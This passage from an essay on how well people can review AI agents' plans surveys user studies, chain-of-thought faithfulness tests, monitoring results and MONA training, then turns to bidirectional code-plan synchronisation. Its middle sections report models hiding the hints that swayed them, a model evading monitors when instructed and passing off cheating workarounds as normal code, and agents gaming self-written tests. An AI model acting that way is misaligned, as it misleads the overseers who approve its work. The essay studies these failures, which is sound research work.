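### What editing did to the plans

The table shows average results for the four groups.

| | No intervention | Supervised the actions | Edited the plan | Did both |
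|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated trust in the plan | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Plan quality (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Tasks completed correctly | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The differences in the last row could be due to chance. Editing did improve the currency plan, whose average rating rose from 2.0 to 2.3 in one group and 2.4 in the other. The agent then completed both trades for 10% and 13% of participants in these groups, compared with none of those who couldn't edit. Ratings for the other two faulty plans fell slightly.

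Editing also made perfect plans worse, lowering their average ratings from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. This mattered most in the alarm task, where the agent succeeded for 95% and 89% of the people who left the plan alone but for 75% and 82% of those who could change it.

Some of this damage probably came from the interface. Participants deleted steps 394 times, far more often than they added or split them. Deleting a step removed everything beneath it, and participants asked for an undo button. They may also have felt they were supposed to change something, since the study gave them editing tools and a small bonus for each good plan. A person working on her own task has less reason to alter a plan she likes.

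Supervising the agent's actions helped most with the trip to Japan, where the plan was sound but the agent chose badly, so reviewing the plan could not have caught the mistake. Supervision raised success from 6% to 23% among people who couldn't edit the plan, and from 3% to 22% among those who could. Across the whole study, about a third of the runs that started from a perfect plan still went wrong.

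People who edited plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and those who supervised the agent's actions reported more effort. People were also less confident about whichever stage they had taken part in. Their caution was reasonable, since nearly half of the tasks failed, but it didn't help them tell good plans from bad ones. One participant who found planning hard wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

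### Would the shop owner do better?

The participants earned about £8 an hour, plus 5p for each good plan or correct result, and the money, flights and television in the tasks weren't theirs. The owner of the online shop has more to lose from a bad plan and would probably read it more carefully.

She also has an advantage over the participants because she knows what she wants. The faults in the study mostly concerned how the agent worked. Participants could find the fault in the currency plan only if they remembered from the tutorial that each step could produce only one action. Noticing that a discount shouldn't apply to delivery is a different skill, and the owner may be better at it. But the study's faulty plans had only two to four main steps, and each was simple to fix. The settings file in the owner's plan is a subtler problem because nothing about it looks wrong.

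GPT-3.5 is very old by late-2026 standards, and newer models write better plans. The AMBIPOM team, led by Zeyu He (not Gaole He), had several models plan answers to the same 200 questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty plans, plus 16 that the software couldn't read, while GPT-5 mini produced five faulty plans.

Better plans don't help people find the remaining faults, and may make those faults easier to miss. A reader who has approved dozens of good plans has less reason to study the next one. Unnecessary edits also matter more when most plans are sound. Suppose that 5 plans in 200 are faulty and a reader fixes two of them. If she also spoils 2% of the other 195, or about four plans, the agent ends up with about seven faulty plans, compared with five if she had approved everything.

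### Repairing plans in AMBIPOM

Tests of plan-editing prototypes show what people can do with better tools, but they mostly don't measure how well people find faults. The AMBIPOM study (He et al.), for example, measured how well people repair plans. It gave 13 people at an industrial research lab eight questions, such as how many chapters the Harry Potter books have on average, each with a plan that might contain errors. Participants had to revise the plan and get the right answer, so unlike someone approving an ordinary plan, they knew to look for mistakes.

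Every participant used two versions of AMBIPOM. Both had a chat panel and an editable graph, so the study doesn't show whether the panel or the graph is better. The fuller version also let them rewrite only a selected part of the plan and have an AI model split or merge steps.

Participants answered 37 of 52 questions correctly with the basic version and 33 of 52 with the fuller one, a gap small enough to be chance. Across both versions, they got a third of the answers wrong, even though they used language models at least daily, knew that the plans might be faulty and spent about eight minutes on each question. However, the finished plans scored at least 2.8 out of 3 on average for containing the essential steps, so some errors must have arisen in the details or while the agents worked.

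The researchers also saw participants check less as the sessions went on. Participants recomputed numbers and inspected intermediate results early on, but later tended to accept answers that looked plausible. Tiredness is a likely cause, since sessions lasted between 70 minutes and almost three hours.

People's preferences were a poor guide to what gave them control. In the basic version, they rated manual edits as a closer match to their intentions than written requests to the AI model (6.4 compared with 5.6 out of 7). Yet nobody chose manual editing, which took more work, as their overall favourite way to change a plan.

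A language model also had difficulty with this kind of repair. In a test by He and colleagues, GPT-5.4 played the user and commented on the 51 faulty plans from GPT-3.5 Turbo. When it commented on the whole plan, 20 of the revised plans gave the right answer, but only one did when it had to pick out the faulty part and comment only on that. Many of the plans had several connected defects, such as a step that expected information under a different name from the one an earlier step had used.

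### Whether trying again explains Plover's results

Plover's evaluation also measured repair, but one of the system's designers made the repairs. The researchers first ran Plover without human help on 38 computer tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reportedly failed in earlier tests, and 12 succeeded. The first author then repeated the other 26, stepping in about twice per task to edit the plan, give a short instruction or mark a screenshot. *Plover* reports that 23 of the 26 improved, with 17 succeeding completely and six partly.

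Some of these tasks might have succeeded on a second attempt without help, since agents' results vary from run to run and the researchers chose the 26 tasks because the first attempt had gone badly. They don't report repeating those tasks without help. If unaided second attempts had succeeded at the same rate as the first attempts, which produced 12 successes, about eight of the 26 tasks would have succeeded. That estimate is probably too high, because the easier tasks had already been excluded, but luck could account for a noticeable part of the gain.

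Luck is unlikely to explain all 17 successes. But the person who intervened knew the system thoroughly, and the researchers describe the result as an upper bound on what could be repaired, not typical performance. Plover also replans automatically when it detects that the agent is stuck, and the researchers credit some of the recoveries to that feature alone.

The failures are more relevant to plan review, because two of the three tasks that the author couldn't rescue began with a planning error that affected everything after it. Such errors are worth finding before the work starts, but the experiment doesn't show that anyone could have found them then.

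Another test in the same paper suggests why faults in a plan might be hard to see. The researchers compared 25 of Plover's plans with recorded examples of the same tasks. The agent could do 97% of the steps, but the plans covered only 62% of the phases in the recordings. A reader who checks only whether each step makes sense could approve such a plan without noticing what is missing. Some of the mismatch may come from the task descriptions, which an AI model wrote by guessing the purpose of each recording.

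### Cocoa and Magentic-UI

The evaluations of Cocoa and Magentic-UI also leave open whether people find the faults in a plan. In a lab study, sixteen researchers compared Cocoa with a chat-based assistant. They found Cocoa's agent easier to steer and the system about as easy to use. The study didn't start from failed runs, so the result can't be explained by people getting a second attempt. But it reflects how much control people felt they had, and someone can feel in control of a plan while overlooking its main fault.

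Magentic-UI measured an agent's success using AI models in place of users. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools, the agent answered about 30% correctly by itself and about 52% when it could consult a simulated user who had extra information about the task. This shows that an agent benefits from being given information it lacks, such as the shop owner's rule on reusing codes. However, unlike the simulated user, who already had the useful information, the owner would have to realise that her rule was relevant.

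### Approving single actions

Research on permission prompts has involved more people, including 1,053 testers in a study by Anthropic. They refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers knew they were in a study but not that it was about how they responded to dangerous commands.

Tiredness explains only part of the testers' poor result. Even early in a session, they refused only about 17% of the commands they should have stopped.

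The testers also added little to the automatic check. Auto mode missed 116 of the commands, and the testers refused only six of those. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. It also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm, and users of auto mode may have differed from the others in ways that affected the comparison.

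Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, accepts that asking people to confirm every few steps doesn't keep them safe. But he isn't satisfied with the automatic check either, and would rather find a practical way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

The share of faults that people miss in plans could be higher or lower than 86%. People usually see a plan once, before the work starts, while they can get dozens of permission prompts in a session. Users also reject plans much more often than single actions, which suggests that they give plans more thought. However, any programmer who reads a command that deletes a database can see that it's dangerous. Most faults in plans are less obvious, and some are missing steps.

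The comparison with auto mode applies even less well to plans. Software can recognise that deleting a database is dangerous, because that is true in almost any project, but it can't detect that the owner's settings file breaks her rule about reusing codes unless she has given it the rule. An automatic check can therefore handle many permission prompts for her, but it can't replace her in reviewing the parts of a plan that depend on what she wants.

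### Pointing people to decisions

If readers approve faulty plans because every step looks reasonable, it might help to show the action that the agent expects to take beside each step, as He, Demartini and Gadiraju suggest. In the currency task, people would then have seen one trade next to a step that described two. The researchers haven't tested the idea, but it is encouraging that distrust rose after participants saw the result of that task.

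He and colleagues propose automatic warnings for AMBIPOM, for example when a step isn't connected to the rest of the plan or needs information that no earlier step provides. These were among the most common faults in the AI-written plans, and ordinary software can find them. People could then concentrate on whether the plan does what they want.

An interface can also show people the choices that the agent made for them. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested a side panel called Sidecar, which reads an agent's work in progress and points out decisions that the user never specified. Sixteen people made a web application and a video, with and without the panel. Sidecar helped them notice gaps in their instructions that they would otherwise have discovered only in the finished work.

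It also increased their mental workload. Participants didn't mind thinking harder about the task, but they also spent effort working out how Sidecar's suggestions related to what the agent was doing. The suggestions worked best when they concerned the agent's immediate work, and were more tiring when they were frequent or about steps too far ahead. For the shop owner, a useful message would be something like "The agent is storing codes in a file that doesn't record who has used them," though she would still have to connect that to her rule.

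### Asking questions before showing a plan

A system can spare her that step by asking about the rule directly. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, built one for people who want a website but can't write a professional specification. It works like this:

1. An AI model divides the request into a tree of smaller topics, such as what the site does and how it displays information.
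2. It takes one topic at a time and asks closed questions, in which the user chooses between options or ranks them. She can also answer that she doesn't know or doesn't care.
3. It summarises her answers and uses them to revise the topics that remain.
4. When no topics are left, a model writes the specification from everything she has chosen.

To test the system, the researchers had AI models write detailed requirements for 37 existing websites and treated these as what the user wanted. Another AI model played the user and began with a vague request such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform". The score was the share of the hidden requirements that the finished specification met. The table compares the question system with coding tools that asked nothing and with an ordinary conversation.

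| Model writing the specification | No questions | Ordinary conversation | Closed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 50% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 57% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46% | 36% | 55% |

The paper's headline 54% improvement is the rise from 36% to 55% with Gemini, where ordinary conversation did worse than asking no questions. With Claude, closed questions scored only two percentage points higher than no questions, which could be chance. The gain with GPT-5 is much more convincing. When the researchers tested parts of the system separately on GPT-5, closed questions alone helped modestly, and carrying earlier answers into later topics helped more.

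A simulated user with a full set of requirements can answer almost any question about them, but the shop owner may not have decided yet whether customers can reuse a code. Zhou and colleagues also hired one real non-expert, who worked from requirements the researchers supplied. Over ten cases, the specifications matched the requirements better as this person answered more questions. That is encouraging, but it measures how well the system draws out what someone wants, not whether that person can find faults in a plan.

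For some faults, that difference may not matter. The owner can answer "Can a customer use the same code more than once?" in a few seconds, without knowing anything about settings files or databases. She only has to make a choice instead of finding the fault herself. This works only if the AI model asks, however, and she can't see which questions it left out. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the system may build on an early misunderstanding as it accumulates answers.

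Questions can also force people to choose without knowing what follows. *AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent planning how to train an image classifier. In the terminal, the agent asked the user to choose between two programming frameworks before it showed the later steps. The AgentClick tool instead shows the whole plan as editable cards. There, the user saw the training step and added an instruction to save the classifier every ten rounds, which a question about frameworks wouldn't have prompted. This is a demonstration by the tool's designers, who haven't tested whether other users would notice the same things.

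An agent could combine the two approaches by asking the owner about reusing codes, writing the plan from her answer and marking the steps that depend on it. She would then have fewer faults to find and some idea of where to look, but she would still need to check the rest of the plan for anything the agent hadn't asked about.

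## Whether a plan shows what the agent intends and what will follow

A plan can mislead even a reader who finds no mistakes in it. Suppose the shop owner's agent writes that it will keep the discount codes in a settings file because they will rarely change. Its real reason may be that a comment in the old code suggested a settings file. The agent may also have an unstated aim, such as getting its tests to pass with as little work as possible. Even if the plan is entirely truthful, the owner may not foresee what will follow from it. An agent can also fail to follow its plan without any hidden aim, but that is a separate problem.

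### Reasons that models leave out

Most of the evidence on missing reasons comes from the text that models generate while reasoning, before they answer. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether this text mentions hints that changed a model's answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes their results and repeats the experiment on other models. It works like this:

1. A model answers a multiple-choice question.
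2. It gets the same question with a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion or an answer key hidden in the question's data. In Young's version, the hint always points to a wrong answer.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the researchers conclude that the hint influenced it.
4. They check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Young reports that Chen and colleagues found Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young tested 12 models on 498 questions and found that they acknowledged such hints 70% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 40% to 90%.

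These percentages depend heavily on the hints used and how the answers are judged. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's version of the test, perhaps because the hints were more explicit and the AI judge accepted vaguer acknowledgements. A second way of judging the same answers raised the average for all 12 models from 70% to 83%. Models acknowledged 79% of hints that claimed to come from a stolen answer key, but only 36% of those that claimed the model had given the same answer before.

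A keyword search also found the hints in about 87% of the reasoning texts but only 29% of the final answers, which are what users would see. This is relevant to plans because agents also write them for users. Young thinks the models suppressed this information, but the prompt only told them to select an answer, so many may have left out the hints because they weren't asked for an explanation.

Models can also leave out their reasons when no hint has been planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary test questions, though less of it in models trained to reason at length.

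Reasoning text has since become less informative in at least one leading model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a second AI model, the monitor, tried to work out what had influenced Astra or how it had done a task. Monitors that read only the reasoning did worse with Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Astra wrote less reasoning, sometimes almost none. On some health questions, a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers, but its reasoning justified them in a way that seemed independent of that opinion.

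Astra's final answers to those questions, however, cited the opinion more often than its predecessor's did. Monitors that saw only actions and final answers also did better with Astra overall, although some of that gain came from errors in the tests. Still, monitors that could read the reasoning text did substantially better than those limited to actions and answers.

Outsiders can't easily compare developers on whether their models' written reasoning is truthful. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) found that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reports a comprehensive set of tests for this. A model can invent a justification after settling on an answer, or write text that helps it compute the answer without describing the computation. No single test detects both problems, so they recommend several.

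### Using a stated reason to predict behaviour

If a model's stated reason is the real one, it should help people predict what the model will do in similar cases. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 18 models. In one task, a model decided whether a patient had heart disease and explained its decision. Other AI models then predicted what the first model would decide about a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it.

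The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation provided:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

For example, if an explanation raised accuracy from 70% to 77%, it would provide 7 of the 30 points needed to reach 100%, or 23%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Models' own explanations also helped more than other models' explanations of the same decisions, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that an outside observer lacks.

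But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that every predictor guessed wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more sceptical about such explanations. It also notes that a model may give different answers and explanations when asked the same thing twice, so one mismatch doesn't prove an explanation was false.

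The owner could try a version of this test herself. If the agent says it chose a settings file because discount codes rarely change, she could ask it to plan a gift-card feature, where balances change with every purchase. If it still chose a settings file in several separate attempts, the reason it gave probably didn't determine its original choice. The test would take time, so it makes sense only when she expects to rely on the same reasoning again.

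### Claims that actions can confirm

A plan also differs from reasoning text because it names future actions. The owner can't observe why the agent chose a settings file, but she or a program can check whether it used one.

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) measured the two kinds of claim separately in simulated poker. When AI players had to state each decision on a labelled line, their actions contradicted that line less than 2% of the time. When a program tried to find the decision in ordinary prose, it reported contradictions in 22% to 26% of cases, largely because it mistook options the model was considering for its final choice. Agents with vague plans may therefore look less reliable than they are.

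The stated decisions didn't always follow from the stated reasons, though. In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly wrote down a rule for when to raise and numbers that satisfied it, but then decided to call. Such lapses made up about a third of the Haiku errors that Wang could classify, but only 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's. Nearly all of Haiku's lapses were too cautious, and they were half as frequent when it was told to apply the rule mechanically.

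*Engineering Simplicity* (2026) found a similar pattern in auctions where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you. The AI bidders' mistakes came from choosing bad plans. When their plans named an amount, their bids differed from it by less than a dollar on average.

These agents had to carry out only one action before the next decision, which is much easier than following ten steps in order. Still, the results suggest treating a plan's specific steps as commitments and its reasons as weaker evidence.

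General promises are less useful than specific ones. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), all the agents strongly committed to following their rules, but then broke them under pressure in 3% to 6% of runs. Because every agent made the same promise, nobody could use it to predict which runs would go wrong. An owner learns about as little from "I will respect all your constraints". She can check a specific commitment, such as "I will not change the database layout".

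### An aim the plan doesn't state

Comparing an agent's actions with its plan won't reveal a hidden aim if the agent can pursue that aim while carrying out every step. Suppose the checkout agent has learned to get tests to pass by any means available. It can write the planned tests for valid, expired and misspelt codes but choose examples so easy that faulty code passes them, and its actions would still match the plan.

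An agent can leave a shortcut out of its plan without a human-like intention to deceive, perhaps because its training rewarded passing tests and never rewarded mentioning shortcuts. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues trained models in a way that led them to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned doing so in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

The wording of a plan can also make a shortcut sound harmless. In coding tests where models could cheat, OpenAI found that Astra often described a workaround as a normal way to organise the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol was more open about bypassing a restriction. OpenAI doesn't think this was necessarily deliberate concealment, but a person approving the work would be misled either way.

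OpenAI also found that Astra can sometimes evade monitoring when testers instruct it to, so an innocent-looking plan is weak evidence that an agent has no hidden aim. Tests that the agent neither wrote nor saw are better evidence, at least for the behaviour they cover. The finding doesn't show that Astra hides aims in everyday work, and overall it respected safety and security restrictions more often than its predecessor.

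### Training agents to win approval

Developers could train agents through reinforcement learning, rewarding an agent each time a user approves its plan so that it becomes more likely to produce similar plans. If people are good at judging plans, the agent should learn to write better ones. But the agent is rewarded for any plan that looks good to the user, even if the plan is bad.

Suppose the owner's agent writes two versions of the checkout plan with the same steps, but only one warns that customers will be able to reuse discount codes unless she allows a change to the database. If she approves the version without the warning at once and sends the other back with questions, training will favour leaving the warning out, even though the agent never set out to mislead her.

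Approval could be a weak signal of a plan's quality. In He, Demartini and Gadiraju's study, people who couldn't edit plans trusted faulty ones as often as perfect ones. Rewarding an agent for their trust would not, on average, have favored perfect plans over faulty ones. Anything else that affected trust, such as a confident tone, could then have had more influence on what the agent learned.

Rewarding the agent for the finished work instead can teach it to influence how people or software measure the result. This training would also reward a plan that made the final check easier to pass.

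### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to prevent this second problem. The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an action to increase its own reward plus the rewards that come later:

reward now + expected later rewards

MONA trains each action to increase only this:

reward now + overseer's approval

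The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer may consider distant effects, but the approval can't depend on what happens afterwards. An agent can still learn to make long-term plans if the overseer sees their value, but it gets no reward for a step that turns out to be useful if the overseer didn't expect it to be.

One of the researchers' tests resembles the last two steps of the checkout plan, in which the agent writes tests for its own code. They used Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model, and told it to act as a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve. Each task had two steps:

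1. The model read a programming problem and wrote ten tests, each giving an input and the correct output. Another AI model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem.
2. The first model wrote a program and earned a reward according to how many of its own tests the program passed.

This arrangement gives the model an obvious way to cheat. If the problem is to recognise prime numbers, the model can write ten tests that all use primes. Every test is correct, but a program that always answers "yes" will pass them all.

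Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the rewards for passing the tests also reinforced the way the model had written them. It learned to write tests that were easy to pass, often with the same answer for every input. Its reward rose during training, but its programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests.

MONA used the same scores but credited the test-writing step only with its immediate quality score. The model earned less reward in training but wrote programs that did better on the separate tests. The researchers trained the model ten times with each method. The model tried the cheating strategy under both methods, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

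In this test, MONA prevented the cheating even though the overseer never noticed that the tests were too easy. But it doesn't stop cheating within a single step, so the model could still write a program that recognised the ten test inputs and returned the expected outputs. More importantly for plan review, Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that agents trained this way still have an incentive to make the overseer think an action is good.

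If the approved step is the plan itself, MONA rewards the agent for getting its plan approved. This removes the incentive to include something in the plan that will lead to reward later without the overseer's knowledge, but the overseer still has to judge plans well. The researchers suggest that approvals during training could draw on prediction markets, competitions or whole research projects, which is far more scrutiny than the shop owner would give five steps on a screen.

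### The cost in performance

An agent trained with MONA won't learn to take steps whose value the overseer can't see, even excellent ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37" in the 2016 match between AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a mistake and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer judging it beforehand would probably have given it a low score.

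The size of this loss depends on the overseer. When the researchers added random errors to the approvals in a simple grid game, agents rewarded one step at a time had more trouble completing the task. Letting them learn from rewards a few steps ahead helped, but looking too far ahead brought the cheating back. Even with large errors, the researchers found a range in between where the agent did the task properly.

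Another MONA experiment based approval on outcomes, by having a fixed model finish the task and scoring the result. The agent learned to exploit that score, so the cheating returned again. Overseers who want MONA's protection therefore have to give up some of the feedback that would show them which plans work.

Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA for future agents whose strategies people may be unable to evaluate. They don't recommend it for current systems, where they prefer better monitoring.

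### Honest plans that people can't evaluate

Move 37 also shows that a step can be completely visible and still impossible to judge. Everyone watching knew the rules of the game and could see where the stone went, but they couldn't see how the move would affect the rest of the match.

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI ruin*, argues that people generally couldn't foresee all the effects of a superhuman AI's plan. A plan affects the world through people, markets and machines that nobody fully understands, and an AI that is better than people in some field will consider possibilities they miss. Yudkowsky concludes that a plan powerful enough to protect the world from dangerous AI would be too complex for people to check. A person who approved it would be relying on the AI's aims, and the plan can't establish what those are.

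The argument is weaker for tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. A computer can verify a formal mathematical proof that no person could have found, because each step has to follow fixed rules. Similarly, the owner can check parts of the checkout by comparing totals on sample orders, without understanding how the code calculates them.

But she can't check in the same way whether discounts will make the shop more profitable. They might attract new customers, or lead existing ones to wait for the next code. Yudkowsky's argument applies best to this second kind of plan, which has no complete list of conditions to test.

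People don't usually need to foresee every effect of something before approving it. A patient can reasonably agree to surgery without understanding it, because the surgeon has training, a record of past operations and colleagues who would notice malpractice. An AI could build up a record too, but an AI with a hidden aim might behave well on ordinary tasks and differently when the stakes are much higher, so its record would be less reassuring in those cases.

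### Competing plans and critics

Eric Drexler's "open agency model" offers an answer to this. It uses a variety of AI models to propose plans, others to criticise them, and others to carry out limited tasks under supervision, rather than asking people to evaluate one plan from one powerful agent. Drexler notes that the same pattern suits ordinary work such as travel planning, where the limited task is making the reservations.

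Comparing competing plans can reveal a hidden choice. If one plan for the checkout keeps the codes in a settings file and another adds a database table, the owner will ask why the second needs the table. Learning that it records which customers have used each code would remind her of the rule that the first plan leaves out. A critic could also point out the omission directly, so that she would have to check one specific objection instead of searching the whole plan for something missing.

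How much critics help depends on whether they make different mistakes. If each of three critics misses half of all serious faults, together they will miss only one in eight if their mistakes are unrelated, but still half if they all miss the same faults. Critics based on similar models could easily miss the same faults, and a critic may also be a poor judge of plans, like the AI judge in Oota and colleagues' study.

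Yudkowsky also expects that superintelligent systems could cooperate against the people who set them to compete. Using different models and giving them separate information would make this harder but wouldn't guarantee that they stayed independent. This objection is weaker for today's agents, whose AI critics are more likely to miss a fault than to conspire to hide it.

Limited steps help because people can see some results before approving more. The owner could offer discounts to a small group of customers for a month and compare their spending with everyone else's. She could then measure the effect on profit instead of predicting it. But a month may be too short to show whether customers have learned to wait for discounts. Some actions also can't be tried on a small scale or undone, so people still have to judge those plans before they can see the results.

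## Keeping a plan and its result consistent in both directions

When the agent finishes the checkout, the shop has two descriptions of its discounts, one in the plan and one in the code. The owner may later edit the plan and ask for code to match, and a programmer may fix the code without opening the plan. A change to either the plan or the code has to be carried over to the other without destroying anything else in it.

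Programmers using model-driven engineering ran into this problem when they began to edit generated code. A programmer might correct a generated class by hand, then lose the correction when a colleague changed the diagram it came from and ran the generator again. If the colleague left the diagram alone, the correction survived, but the diagram no longer described the program. Engineers called their efforts to keep the diagram and the code consistent *round-trip engineering*, the subject of Sendall and Küster's *Taming Model Round-Trip Engineering* (2004).

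### Two functions and two laws

Database researchers had met an older form of the problem. A database can show people a *view*, which is a simplified version of the stored data, and anyone who edits the view expects the stored data to change to match. Foster, Greenwald and colleagues (2007), in *Combinators for Bi-Directional Tree Transformations*, link the two with a pair of functions:

- get(s) extracts a view *v* from a source *s*.
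- put(v, s) takes a view, which someone may have edited, together with the old source, and returns a new source.

In one of their examples, an address book holds a phone number and a web address for each person. The view shows only names and phone numbers. In the view, someone changes Pat's number, removes Chris and adds Jo. The put function writes Pat's new number into the address book and keeps Pat's web address, which is only in the old source. It drops Chris's whole entry. Jo needs a web address too, but neither the view nor the old source has one, so put fills in a default.

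Foster and colleagues expect get and put to obey two laws. One is GetPut:

put(get(s), s) = s

In words, if someone extracts a view and puts it back unedited, the source stays exactly as it was. The other is PutGet:

get(put(v, s)) = v

If someone puts an edited view into the source and then extracts the view again, she gets back exactly what she put in.

### The laws at the checkout

For the shop, the source is the program and the view is the plan. A very small version of the checkout program has four lines:

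1. Add up the prices of the goods.
2. If the customer has entered a valid code, take 10% off.
3. Round the result to a whole penny.
4. Add the delivery charge.

A programmer added line 3 by hand after a discount on a £19.99 order produced a price of £17.991, which the payment company rejected. The plan is a single sentence that doesn't mention rounding: "A valid code takes 10% off the goods but not the delivery charge."

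The owner changes 10% to 15% in the plan. A good put function changes only the number in line 2 of the program, so the rounding remains. Reading the plan back from the new program gives 15%, as PutGet requires.

A cruder tool ignores the old program and writes a new one from the plan alone. Even if the owner changes nothing, the new program has only three lines, because the plan doesn't include rounding. This breaks GetPut but not PutGet, since the three-line program still matches the plan. An owner who looked only at the plan wouldn't know the fix was gone until the payment company rejected another order.

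PutGet fails when an edit never reaches the code. If the owner adds "Each customer may use a code only once" and the generator has no rule for that kind of sentence, it may skip the sentence. The plan regenerated from the code will then be missing it.

### What the plan leaves out

Many programs can match one plan. For example, a program identical to the shop's except that it always rounds down would also fit the owner's sentence. The computer scientist Perdita Stevens uses this kind of case in *Towards an algebraic theory of bidirectional transformations* to show why put needs to see the old program. A tool that reads only the plan can produce only one program from it, so it would have to change at least one of these two, even though both already match the plan.

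The old program doesn't always determine how to implement a change to the plan. Suppose the owner adds "Members get 5% off the goods." For a member with a valid 10% code and £100 of goods, the new program could take both discounts off the original price, which leaves £85, or apply one after the other, which leaves £85.50. Both versions match the plan, and both can keep the rounding line. The tool has to choose between them because the old program had no discount for members.

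Stevens considers several ways of choosing. The tool shouldn't pick arbitrarily, because it has to be deterministic. Picking the simplest program could discard the user's work. Asking the user is sometimes the best option, but ideally a programmer would specify beforehand exactly how the tool restores agreement. A default such as "apply discounts one after the other" would work here, if somebody had set it before the owner wrote her sentence.

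The code can also lack information that the plan contains. The owner may have excluded delivery because a courier sets the price, and the plan can record that reason even though the program behaves identically without it. A tool that rebuilt the plan from the code would lose the reason. Hettel, Lawley and Raymond (2008) note in *Model synchronisation* that translations between software models are often not injective, meaning that two different inputs can give the same output, and often partial, meaning that some inputs have no translation. Both properties make the translations hard to reverse.

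### Restoring agreement and doing no harm

In Stevens's account, the plan and the program can each contain information that the other lacks. A consistency relation defines which plans and programs agree, and the tool reads both before it changes either. Stevens requires *correctness*, which means that the two agree when the tool has finished, and *hippocraticness*, which means that the tool changes nothing if they already agreed. In Foster and colleagues' simpler case, where the source contains everything in the view, these requirements amount to PutGet and GetPut.

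Some very bad tools, which Stevens describes as "utterly insane", still meet both requirements. For example, a tool could leave the program alone while it matches the plan, but write a new program from scratch after any edit to the plan. When the owner changes 10% to 15%, the rounding disappears. GetPut allows this because it protects the rounding only while the plan stays the same.

A stricter law, PutPut, would rule this tool out:

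put(v′, put(v, s)) = put(v′, s)

It requires that a second edit completely replace the first. If the owner changes the discount to 15% and then back to 10%, she should get her original program back, including the rounding. The bad tool would leave her with the three-line version.

PutPut is often too strict, however. Stevens gives the example of two lists of composers, one with their dates and the other in an order the user chose. Deleting a composer from the dated list also deletes the matching entry in the ordered list. If the user then restores the composer, the tool puts the entry at the end of the ordered list because its old position is lost. Foster and colleagues don't require PutPut either, because several of their basic operations can't satisfy it. Stevens suggests a looser aim, that a slight disagreement between the two sides should lead to only a small change.

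### Protected regions and one-way generation

Foster and colleagues' solution was a small programming language in which every expression defines both a get and its matching put. It has rules for checking that translations built from smaller ones still obey the laws. However, programmers can write only the translations that the language can express, and the more get is allowed to do, the harder it is to define a sensible put. Foster and colleagues used the language to synchronize bookmarks between different web browsers, but bookmarks are much simpler than program code.

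Some code generators offered cruder protection by using comments to mark the start and end of *protected regions* in the files they wrote. Programmers wrote their own code inside a region, and the generator copied it into the new file on the next run. With a region after line 2, the rounding would survive the change to 15%. But this works only if the generator's designer put a region there and the generator recognises it on the next run. Recognition can fail if someone has renamed or removed the region's part of the diagram.

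Another remedy was to keep generated and hand-written code in separate files. At the shop, a generated class could calculate the discounted price, and a hand-written class could call it and round the answer. The generator can then replace its own file without overwriting the hand-written one. However, programmers have to read two files to follow one calculation, and they can change only what the generated code exposes. If the rounding had to happen halfway through a generated function, they might have no way to insert it.

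Many generators also put a "do not edit" comment at the top of each file. The comment takes almost no effort to add, but it doesn't stop anyone from editing. A programmer who ignores it may lose her work the next time the generator runs.

*One-way generation* makes that comment a rule for the whole project. People edit only the software model and treat the code as disposable, much as programmers treat a compiler's output. Nobody needs a get function, and there are no hand-written fixes to lose. The rounding has to go into the model or the generator's rules. After enough such additions, the model may contain nearly as much detail as the code and be no easier to read. Stevens observes that people would edit one side and regenerate the other if they could, but the necessary information may not be there.

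A tool can store the missing information out of sight, for instance by attaching the rounding line to the diagram as hidden text. Stevens says this is common and can work well, but is "terribly fragile" and no good without complete control of the model.

### AI models as get and put

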